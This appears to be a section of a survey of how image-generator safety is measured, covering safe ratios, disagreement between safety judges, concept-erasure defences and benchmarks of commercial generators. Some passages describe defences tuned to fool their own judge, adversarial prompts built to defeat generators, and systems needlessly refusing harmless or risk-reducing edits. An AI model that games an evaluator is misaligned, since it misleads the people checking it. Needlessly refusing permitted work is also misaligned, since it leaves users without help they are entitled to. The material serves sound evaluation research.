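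This agreement does not hold when the images being compared are very different. LlavaGuard flagged the 1.2% model's outputs as unsafe at 17 times the rate of its training images, which the paper describes as amplification. Llama Guard 3 rated the outputs slightly safer than the training images. The comparison is also uneven, because nine in ten outputs came from adversarial prompts. On harmless prompts, LlavaGuard flagged 0.9% of the outputs, less than the 1.2% it flagged in the training data.

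Even the "0%" label depends on the judge, since Llama Guard 3 flagged about 12.5% of the images in that set. The judges' flagging rates were closer on real photographs, where Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.4% and the other three flagged about 1%.

Small differences may also disappear under another judge. Replacing the 0% model's text encoder with ordinary CLIP lowered the unsafe rate by 1.5 to 2.1 points under three judges, but the rate under the Stable Diffusion filter was 9.2% for both versions. A ranking of generators is most likely to stay the same under another judge when the generators make similar pictures from the same prompts and their unsafe rates are far apart.

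### Broken pictures and ignored prompts

The stage of training can change the ratio more than the training data does. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, the models that made only noise had trained for 12,500 steps. After 25,000 steps, the unsafe rate was 33.5% for the 0% model and 33.7% for the 1.2% model, so a test at that point would have found almost no effect of the unsafe images. By step 100,000, the 0% model's rate had fallen to 15.6%. The paper doesn't explain the high early rates, but the judge may have classified half-formed bodies as injured.

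The overtrained model whose artefacts LlavaGuard flagged had made about 1,600 passes over some 3,100 harmless pictures, so the team cut this extra training from 20,000 steps to 1,000. Training on the harmless pictures still raised the 0% model's unsafe rate from 15.8% to 24.5%. The team tentatively suggests that the extra training made the images more realistic. If so, a generator's safe ratio can fall simply because its image quality improves.

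A generator that produced a grey square for every prompt would have a perfect safe ratio, so the ratio needs to be read alongside other measures. Many studies report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. The CLIP score measures how closely each image matches its prompt. The grey squares would do very poorly on both.

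In the training experiment, removing the unsafe images left both measures almost unchanged. The FID was 28.1 for the 0% model and 27.9 for the 1.2% model, and the CLIP scores were 0.261 and 0.260. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers a trained generator away from harmful content, worsens both measures more clearly. Meng and colleagues tested it on harmless captions, where the unprotected generator had an FID of 25.2 and a CLIP score of 31.3 (on a scale 100 times larger). The weakest setting gave 26.7 and 31.2, and the strongest gave 36.5 and 29.1.

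Tests on everyday captions can miss damage to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the text embeddings of unsafe terms from those of ordinary ones. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.4% of ordinary terms but 27% of harmless terms from areas such as combat sports, medical emergencies and historical conflicts. A defence that removes everything near the unsafe terms is therefore likely to distort harmless images such as a picture of a boxing match.

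Their results for UCE, a method that edits the generator's weights to remove chosen concepts, support the same conclusion. UCE lowered the CLIP score by 3% on ordinary captions and by 12% on a set of adversarial prompts, where the score measured how well the images matched harmless versions of those prompts.

Needless refusals require a separate count. A filter that blacks out a harmless image lowers that image's CLIP score, but an average over thousands of images can hide this if refusals are rare. If the evaluator drops refused requests before calculating the average, they don't affect it. A useful test includes harmless prompts close to the boundary and reports how many produce no picture or one that no longer fits the request.

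### Removing concepts from a finished generator

Li and colleagues compared four methods for removing harmful concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5: UCE, Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD, and MACE, which was designed to erase many concepts at once. They tested every method on the same prompts and scored the images with their own judge, ImageGuard. The table gives the safe ratios.

| Category | No defence | UCE | Safe Latent Diffusion | ESD | MACE |
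|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.391 | 0.771 | 0.819 | 0.727 | 0.899 |
| Hate | 0.543 | 0.705 | 0.648 | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| Humiliation | 0.532 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.829 |
| Violence | 0.428 | 0.673 | 0.559 | 0.458 | 0.761 |
| Illegal activity | 0.786 | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.800 | 0.823 |
| Disturbing | 0.479 | 0.659 | 0.635 | 0.578 | 0.682 |
| Overall | 0.527 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 0.642 | 0.799 |

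Every method raised every safe ratio, but by very different amounts. ESD nearly doubled the ratio for sexual content but raised the one for violence by only three points. The ratios for illegal activity hardly changed, perhaps because they were already high.

UCE has a higher overall ratio than Safe Latent Diffusion but a lower one for sexual content. The overall ratio is a plain average of the six categories. If sexual prompts made up more than about 44% of the test and the other five categories shared the rest equally, Safe Latent Diffusion would have the higher overall ratio.

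Some of the gaps may be due to chance. The benchmark has about 300 prompts per category. If each prompt produced one image and the two methods' results were independent, the margin of error for a difference would be six to eight points. UCE's 11-point lead on violence exceeds that, but Safe Latent Diffusion's five-point lead on sexual content does not.

MACE leads in every category, but the table has no measure of image quality, so it doesn't show whether the gain came with worse images. Values from another study can't simply fill the gap, because results for the same method can differ widely between studies. *When Safety Collides* gives UCE an FID of 78.7, the worst of the eight defences it tested, while Park and colleagues report 25.3, close to the 24.5 of their unprotected generator. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion and probably different lists of concepts to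 remove.

### Steering away from several harms at once

Adding harms to a defence's list can weaken the defence. At each step of generation, Safe Latent Diffusion calculates the direction in which a list of harmful words would pull the image and pushes the other way. When the list covers several categories, it combines their directions, which can partly cancel out. *When Safety Collides* tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts.

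| Categories on the list | Harmful rate, sexual prompts | Harmful rate, violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, the harmful rate rose from 3.2% when the defence's word list covered only sexual content to 48.8% when it covered all seven categories. The same pattern appeared with shorter and longer word lists, with Stable Diffusion 3, and with SAFREE, a defence that changes the prompt's embedding instead of the image.

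The evidence that reducing one harm increases another is weaker. Steering away from hate raised the harmful rate on sexual prompts by 5.2 points, which is about the margin of error for two independent sets of 500 images. A shorter word list and SAFREE gave similar increases, but both comparisons used the same unprotected baseline. With a more detailed word list the increase was 0.2 points, and with Stable Diffusion 3 the rate fell slightly.

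This experiment used NudeNet to judge images from the sexual prompts and Q16 to judge images from the violent ones, so a defence that replaced nudity with violence on a sexual prompt would have counted as a success.

An overall ratio can favour the narrower defence. With equal numbers of sexual and violent prompts, the list with only sexual content gives a harmful rate of 14.8%, while the full list gives 31.2%. Separate rates for each category show that the narrower defence still leaves a quarter of the images from violent prompts harmful.

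As a remedy, the study proposes steering away, at each step, from only the category that the emerging image most resembles. On a larger set of prompts written to test video generators, this cut the harmful rate of Safe Latent Diffusion from 25.2% to 9.8%.

Some defences do not weaken when they combine categories. In the self-harm test by Yuan and colleagues, the self-harm embedding gave an unsafe rate of 23.5% alone and 10.3% when combined with the four original embeddings. These levels are uncertain because the judge had no self-harm head, but the effect is in the opposite direction to that in the steering experiment. Whether the categories conflict therefore seems to depend on how a defence combines them.

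### The same defences under a second judge

Yuan and colleagues scored two versions of Stable Diffusion and seven defences with both the five-head classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion* and LlavaGuard, so their results can show whether the ranking of these nine systems depends on the judge. The table gives the rank correlation between the two judges' orderings, calculated from the published rates. It is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

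| Prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 1.00 |
| Violent | 0.88 |
| Disturbing | 0.79 |
| Political | −0.02 |
| Average of the four rates | 0.88 |

The judges ranked all nine systems in the same order on sexual prompts, but their rankings were unrelated on political prompts, for which LlavaGuard has no category. A second judge therefore confirms a result only for harms that both judges cover. The average rates are still highly correlated, so anyone who checked only the overall ranking would miss the disagreement on political prompts.

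In *TIDIER*, Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026) report a similar check on a defence against hateful images. They used LlavaGuard as their main judge and rescored the same images with the five-head classifier, Q16 and OpenAI's moderation service. The rank correlations were at least 0.90, and a version of their own method had the lowest rate under all three. Correlations that high still allow close competitors to swap ranks. With nine methods, for example, the correlation would be 0.93 even if four separate pairs of neighbours swapped.

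The choice of generator can matter as much as the choice of judge. In the same study, Safe Latent Diffusion lowered the toxicity measured by LlavaGuard from 0.28 to 0.17 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the larger SDXL model, toxicity was 0.31 without the defence and 0.32 with it.

Changing the judge often alters a defence's measured gain more than it alters the ranking of defences. On sexual prompts, the two judges in the test by Yuan and colleagues gave similar unsafe rates for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 71.2% and 72.2%. After UCE had removed the unsafe concepts, the rate was 1.8% with the five heads, a 97% reduction, and 11.3% with LlavaGuard, an 84% reduction. SafeGen, another defence that changes the generator's weights, showed the same drop in measured gain with LlavaGuard. But the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion showed a larger gain with LlavaGuard, reducing the average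 of the four rates by 59%, compared with 42% with the five heads.

UCE works from a list of words and does not train against a classifier, so tuning to a classifier cannot explain its gap. A defence changes how the images look as well as how many are unsafe, and one judge may be worse at recognising the unsafe images that remain.

### Defences tuned to their own judge

The risk is greater when the developer uses the scoring judge to build the defence, because training then rewards any change that lowers the judge's score, whether the image becomes safer or just harder for the judge to recognise. Suppose 40% of a generator's images are unsafe and the judge flags 80% of these with no false positives, giving a measured rate of 32%. A defence lowers the true rate to 30%, but the judge flags only 20% of the remaining unsafe images, so the measured rate falls to 6%. The apparent reduction is 81%,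 while the real one is 25%. A second judge whose recall stayed at 80% would give a measured rate of 24%.

Some studies use the same classifier in a defence and in its evaluation. *DiSCO* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites a prompt only if a safety check flags the first image as unsafe, and its success-rate formula includes the same check. If one classifier does both jobs, an unsafe image that it misses is neither repaired nor counted. Meng and colleagues used NudeNet to screen the images that trained their defence and to score its output, but they reduced the risk by also having a vision-language model and human reviewers check the training images.

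None of these studies measures how much of a gain comes from tuning to the judge. A direct test would be to train the same defence twice, once with the scoring judge and once with a different one, and have people label the output of both. In Friedrich and colleagues' training experiment, the relative reduction was similar under the three judges that were not used to filter the data. But filtering training data gives a model little chance to exploit one classifier's weaknesses, so this result may not apply to defences that optimise a judge's score directly.

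People trying to evade a classifier look for unsafe images that it passes. Scoring such images with the same classifier will overstate the safe ratio, so an evaluator should use a judge that the attack did not target. Yuan and colleagues scored their defences on adversarial prompts with two judges, the five heads and LlavaGuard. For UCE, the five heads gave an average unsafe rate of 6.0% and LlavaGuard gave 12.7%. The team avoided a large human evaluation because of the toxic content, and acknowledges that blind spots in the two judges could affect its results.

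## Comparing released image generators by their safe ratio

Released generators differ in training data, size, safeguards and image quality all at once, so comparing them can show which one produced more unsafe images in a test, but it can rarely show why.

### Seventeen open models from 2022 to 2026

Besides training their own models, Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight generators (models anyone can download and run) released between October 2022 and early 2026. They ran their mostly adversarial prompts through the generators and scored the images with LlavaGuard. Newer models tended to have higher unsafe rates, which rose by about six percentage points a year, or roughly 20 points over the whole period.

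The Spearman rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58 (p = 0.015), meaning that a correlation at least this strong would occur about 1.5% of the time if the two were unrelated. A correlation of 0.58 typically means that the newer of two models has the higher unsafe rate in about seven pairs out of ten. With only 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Models from the same developer also tend to share data and methods, so the 17 models provide fewer than 17 independent observations.

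Friedrich and colleagues discuss several possible causes. Developers competing to scale up may have neglected to clean their training data. Their policies also differ in scope, so a company that blocks only illegal material can meet its own policy and still score poorly on LlavaGuard's nine categories. Newer models may also be better at drawing what the prompt asks for, so a violent prompt that once produced a blur now produces a recognisable attack.

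There is some evidence for this last explanation. The extra training on harmless pictures, described earlier for one model, raised the unsafe rate of all seven of the team's own models by 4.0 to 9.6 points. Leng and colleagues found a similar effect with 30 unsafe prompts translated into Chinese. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced no unsafe images because they could not interpret the prompts and produced damaged or unrelated pictures. VILA-U, a model that handles both language and images, could interpret them and had an unsafe rate of 24%.

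Better drawing is unlikely to fully explain the increase in unsafe images. Across the 17 models, the rates for hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while the rate for nudity stayed flat. Better drawing should have raised all three, so something else probably kept the nudity rate from rising. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers filter for nudity and leave other categories largely unfiltered. Size alone also seems to have little effect. When the team tripled the size of its own generator, the unsafe rate fell from 16.6% to 16.3% with filtered training data and from 20.6% to 19.7% with unfiltered data.

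The choice of judge could also have caused the published trend, which relies on LlavaGuard alone. If LlavaGuard detects a wound more readily in a sharp picture than in a smudged one, the measured share of harmful pictures would rise even if the true share stayed the same. The first author also works at Black Forest Labs, which develops the FLUX image generators and supplied some of the computing. The trend is therefore weak evidence that developers have become less careful.

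### Fifteen generators under one judge

*T2ISafety* (Li et al.) compared 15 generators using the same prompts and its own judge, ImageGuard. The prompts came from public collections, and three language models had to agree on each prompt's category. It used 1,787 prompts for six categories of toxic content, such as violence and hate, and 646 for privacy, which covers public figures, identity documents and intellectual property. The table gives the safe ratios.

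| Generator | Toxic content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.826 | 0.672 |
| Playground 2.5 | 0.642 | 0.518 |
| Kandinsky 3 | 0.633 | 0.521 |
| LlamaGen | 0.632 | 0.720 |
| SDXL-Lightning | 0.617 | 0.579 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.600 | 0.340 |
| Kandinsky 2.2 | 0.596 | 0.443 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.591 | 0.452 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.568 | 0.477 |
| Show-o | 0.549 | 0.742 |
| HunyuanDiT | 0.531 | 0.509 |
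| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.527 | 0.556 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.511 | 0.517 |
| PixArt-α | 0.501 | 0.356 |
| VILA-U | 0.363 | 0.568 |

The two columns rank the models differently. VILA-U is last on toxic content but fifth on privacy, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is sixth on toxic content and last on privacy. Neither column shows steady improvement or decline across versions of Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues conclude that a newer version is not necessarily safer.

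Many of the gaps between generators on toxic content are small. If each prompt produced one image, the margin of error for a difference between two of them would be about three points, so the order from fifth to eighth place could be due to chance. The top and bottom places are clearer. VILA-U was also often among the least safe models when Leng and colleagues used other prompts and judged the images with OpenAI's Moderation API.

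SDXL leads by 18 points, and its two faster versions, SDXL-Lightning and SDXL-Turbo, score 21 and 32 points below it. SDXL's lead is far too large to be chance, but it may not carry over to other tests. When Kaippilly Mana and colleagues used hateful prompts and judged the images with LlavaGuard, SDXL's toxicity was slightly higher than that of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The category rates raise doubts about the overall scores. Li and colleagues published category rates for 12 of the generators, and for all 12 the average of the six toxic categories is 2 to 12 points higher than the overall score. PixArt-α is last of the 12 by overall score but eighth by the average of its category rates. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a safe ratio for hate of 0.969 in one table and 0.543 in the table used to compare defences. Li and colleagues do not explain these differences.

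PixArt-α's overall score also masks large differences between categories. Of the 12 generators, it has the highest safe ratio for sexual content (0.957) and the lowest for disturbing content (0.151). Li and colleagues describe it as prone to sexual and hateful images, which contradicts their own table.

ImageGuard, the model that classified the images, may not be equally accurate for all 15 generators. The team trained it on images from ten of them, but not on images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, HunyuanDiT, LlamaGen, Show-o or VILA-U. If it makes more errors on unfamiliar styles, the safe ratios of these five are less reliable.

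The ranking of generators can also change with the prompts. For its *InGuard* report, Alibaba ran pornographic prompts from six benchmarks through five recent open-weight models. FLUX.2 had the lowest unsafe rate on five of the benchmarks, ranging from 1.2% to 30.5%. On the sixth, Ring-A-Bell, its rate was 52.8%, the second highest. Ring-A-Bell's prompts were optimised to defeat older versions of Stable Diffusion.

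### Two figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4

*T2ISafety* gives Stable Diffusion 1.4 a safe ratio of 0.568. *Unsafe Diffusion* reports an unsafe rate of 18.92% for the same model, which implies a safe ratio of 0.81. The two studies differ in their prompts, harm categories and judges.

The prompts probably account for most of the gap. More than a third of the images in *Unsafe Diffusion* came from harmless captions, while every toxicity prompt in *T2ISafety* belongs to a harmful category. Excluding the caption images lowers the safe ratio from 0.81 to 0.71. The remaining prompts include 4chan posts, which yielded relatively few unsafe images. The Lexica prompts are the closest match to *T2ISafety* because people wrote those for image generators too. Based on the published rates, the safe ratio for the Lexica prompts is about 0.61, only four points above the *T2ISafety* figure.

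The difference in categories has partly the opposite effect. Without its political category, *Unsafe Diffusion* would give a safe ratio of 0.85 to 0.87, as calculated earlier. *T2ISafety* adds categories for humiliation and illegal activity.

The effect of the judge is harder to estimate. *Unsafe Diffusion* used its five-head classifier, which flagged slightly too few images in its own test and did much worse on outside data. ImageGuard could have flagged too many. Running both judges on both sets of images would separate the effect of the judge from that of the prompts, but neither team did this.

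Stable Diffusion 1.4 has no single safe ratio, because the result depends on the prompts and the judge. Comparing its 0.81 with SDXL's 0.826 would suggest that the two models are about equally safe, but SDXL scores 26 percentage points higher when both are tested with the same prompts and judge.

### Bare models and whole products

Researchers test a bare model by sending prompts straight to the generator with its safety filters switched off, which measures what the generator can draw. A test of a product measures what reaches the user, so it also includes any other steps a customer's request passes through, such as a filter on the prompt, a chat model that may refuse or rewrite the request, and a filter on the finished image.

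The bare test matters more for open-weight models because, as Friedrich and colleagues point out, anyone who has the weights can remove the filters. The product test is closer to what customers of an online service experience, since they can't remove the filters. But outsiders often can't tell which stage stopped a request, and the result may be out of date as soon as the company changes a filter.

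Companies mostly report the safety of whole products, and some also measure needless refusals. OpenAI's 2025 addendum on image generation in GPT-4o reports both the share of outputs that were not unsafe and a measure of needless refusals. The company's 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, described earlier, separates safe images from blocked requests.

Alibaba's *InGuard* report also gives both measures. With the new safeguard, five open-weight generators reached a safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8%, counting blocked requests as safe. The safeguard disturbed 57.5% to 73.5% fewer harmless requests than conventional filters. Those filters blocked about one harmless request in ten, so the new safeguard still disturbs somewhere between 2.5% and 4.5% of them. Alibaba built the training and test prompts with the same pipeline, so the safeguard may do worse on other prompts.

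Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one model both ways in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. Their benchmark, EditSafetyBench, covers image editing, where the user uploads a picture and says how to change it. They took 330 safe and 330 unsafe images from *UnsafeBench*, spread evenly over its 11 categories, and paired each image with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the image quality, three were to reduce the risk, such as by blurring sensitive details, and three were to add harmful content or make it more prominent or persuasive. This gave 5,940 requests for each of four systems.

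| System | Blocked harmful instructions | Blocked neutral edits of unsafe images | Needlessly blocked edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen editing model, Alibaba's online service | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen editing model, run locally | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column covers neutral edits of safe images and risk-reducing edits of any image. The local Qwen model never refused, so every block by the online version must have come from the surrounding service. The service seems to screen mainly for sexual content. It blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual images, and that category accounts for about half of its blocks on unsafe images.

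Google's and OpenAI's systems reacted much more to the instruction than to the uploaded image. When the instruction was harmful, it made almost no difference whether the image was safe. When the instruction was neutral, the systems accepted more than three-quarters of the unsafe images. Yang and colleagues had chosen the unsafe images with the highest scores from OpenAI's own Moderation API, so they should have been among the easiest for OpenAI to catch. Both systems also refused about 20% of the requests to make an unsafe image less harmful.

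Yang and colleagues recorded only whether a system allowed each request, not whether the resulting image was unsafe. A judge given only the output would count a sharpened photograph of violence as unsafe, although the system added no violence. If the evaluator counts refusals as safe, refusing to blur that photograph would raise the safe ratio. *UnsafeBench* can label a picture of a protest unsafe, but it is debatable whether a system should refuse to brighten one.

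Alibaba's service often returned an unexplained "404" error where the other companies' systems refused, and Yang and colleagues counted these errors as blocks. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu and colleagues counted technical failures separately from refusals, so refusal rates from the two studies are not directly comparable.

### Harms that one picture does not show

Some harmful images contain no nudity, blood or hateful symbols. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial generators would turn false claims into apparent evidence. They collected 1,000 claims on subjects such as elections, health and disasters, and five people checked that each was false. They used templates to turn each claim into ten prompts, one for each format, such as newspaper pages, official documents, phone alerts and chat records. The resulting 10,000 prompts form the benchmark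 EpiReal-Bench.

GPT-5.4 scored each image from 1 to 5 on how fully it conveyed the false claim, and only a 5 counted as a success for the prompt. The team also asked each generator directly whether the claims were true.

| Generator | Claims recognised as false | Images that fully conveyed the claim | Documentary photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT Image 2 | 100% | 77.0% | 23.9% |
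| Google's Nano Banana 2 | 100% | 55.8% | 17.5% |
| xAI's Grok Imagine 2.0 | 58.4% | 89.4% | 74.6% |
| ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash | 45.9% | 73.2% | 23.0% |

GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false but still illustrated most of them. A judge that sees only the image would have to check the facts to notice anything wrong, and most safety judges look for harmful content instead.

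A lower rate in this table doesn't always mean a safer generator. Documentary photographs may rarely earn the top rating, even when the generator produces the requested image, because they have little text in which to state a claim. Ye and colleagues instead attribute their low rates to stronger safeguards. The team may also have tested Nano Banana 2 on a much smaller sample, since its rates are consistent with about 80 images per format instead of 1,000, and its overall rate matches 446 successes out of 799.

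*FVH-Bench* covers the wider range of functional harms described earlier. Zhu and colleagues had five reviewers examine each candidate prompt and kept the 669 that at least four approved. The team tested 11 generators, which refused an average of only 2.45% of these requests. Three vision-language models rated each image from 1 to 5 for how completely it carried out the harmful request, and the average rating was 4.46.

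Ranking the generators by refusal rate alone would be misleading. GPT Image 2 refused most often, at 5.4%, but its images had the highest average rating, 4.93. Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image refused only 0.45% of requests, and its images had the lowest, 3.68. Across the 11 generators, the rank correlation between following the prompt accurately and carrying out the harm was 0.96. This fits the idea that better drawing raises unsafe rates, although the two ratings overlap, since an image that accurately follows a harmful prompt is harmful almost by definition.

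A series of pictures can also be hateful even when each one looks harmless on its own. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Nazi picture book from 1936 as a historical example. In one picture, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. In a later one, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. The antisemitic message comes from the contrast between the two pictures.

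The team adapted 55 stories from 4chan posts into series of two to five prompts, each describing an ordinary scene. They wrote each series in English and Chinese and in three visual styles, and ran each version three times on each of five generators from Google and OpenAI. Of the 4,950 attempts, 4,717 produced every picture in the series. People then judged whether each finished series conveyed the hateful message, and the share that did ranged from 80.4% for Gemini 2.5 Image to 99.0% for GPT Image 2.

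Here too, poor drawing caused the lowest rates. Gemini 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 succeeded with at least 96.9% of the English stories they finished but only about 65% of the Chinese ones. They often garbled the Chinese writing in signs and speech bubbles, which removed the hateful message.

Judges still miss many hateful series when shown all the pictures. The team tested judges on 969 hateful series and 990 harmless ones with similar scenes. LlavaGuard received each series joined into one picture and flagged none of them, so it would have reported a safe ratio of 100% for the hateful series. Q16 flagged 34.9% of the hateful series, and Llama Guard 4, which received the pictures separately, flagged 1.4%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a general model, did best, flagging 67.5%.

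Hateful stories were easier to detect from the prompts than from the pictures. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read all the prompts in a session so far, it caught 97.3% of 110 hateful stories and wrongly flagged about 2% of 110 harmless ones. This method requires access to the whole conversation, which a company has but a researcher with only the finished images does not.

A series of three such pictures would count as three safe images in an ordinary safe ratio. To count it as one hateful story, the evaluator has to score each series as a whole. The ratio then measures the share of series that are safe, so it can't be compared with a ratio based on single images.

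### The dispute over one headline number

The strongest practical argument for a single safe ratio is that measuring it takes little time or money. Friedrich and colleagues generated about a million images in roughly 142 hours of graphics-card time and scored all of them with four classifiers in another 44 hours. At that speed, a test with 10,000 images takes less than two hours on one card. Testing commercial products costs a little more. The 5,940 edits by Yang and colleagues cost about $65 with OpenAI's system and $232 with Google's.

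A single number also makes generators easy to compare and track. The trend across 17 models is visible only because Friedrich and colleagues scored them all the same way. Few buyers or regulators would read 44 category rates for every new model, but they can notice a sudden drop in one number and look more closely.

Critics can reply that the safe ratio hides differences between harm categories that matter when choosing a generator. A children's publisher worried about frightening pictures should avoid PixArt-α, while a company worried only about nudity might choose it. Neither could make that decision from its overall score of 0.501. The ratio also doesn't measure how severe the unsafe images are.

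Supporters of the safe ratio can answer that these objections justify publishing more detail, but not dropping the overall figure. Evaluators already have the category labels, so they can report the rate for each category alongside it. Severity is harder to add because evaluators have to defend their choice of weights, whereas a plain count is at least easy to understand.

Estimating a generator's safe ratio in real usage is a more serious problem. Nine in ten of Friedrich and colleagues' test prompts were adversarial, and Zhu and colleagues warn that their own results do not show how often such harms occur in practice. A company could draw prompts from its own traffic, but outside researchers rarely have access to it. Ordinary requests also produce so few unsafe images that a test needs to be very large. If one image in 10,000 is unsafe, a test with 10,000 images has a 37% chance of finding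 none.

Supporters can reply that a safety test is meant to stress a system, and that the same difficult prompts can reveal changes between versions even if few users would write them. This is a good argument for tracking one generator over time with a fixed set of prompts and a fixed judge, but a weaker one for ranking different generators, because FLUX.2 went from safest to second least safe of five when the prompts changed.

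A fixed test also loses value as developers learn to pass it. A company that wants a better score to help sell its product can refuse more requests, tune the generator to the judge, or train on the published prompts. Testers can expose the first tactic by reporting needless refusals alongside the safe ratio, and the other two by using prompts the company has not seen and a judge it did not use in development.
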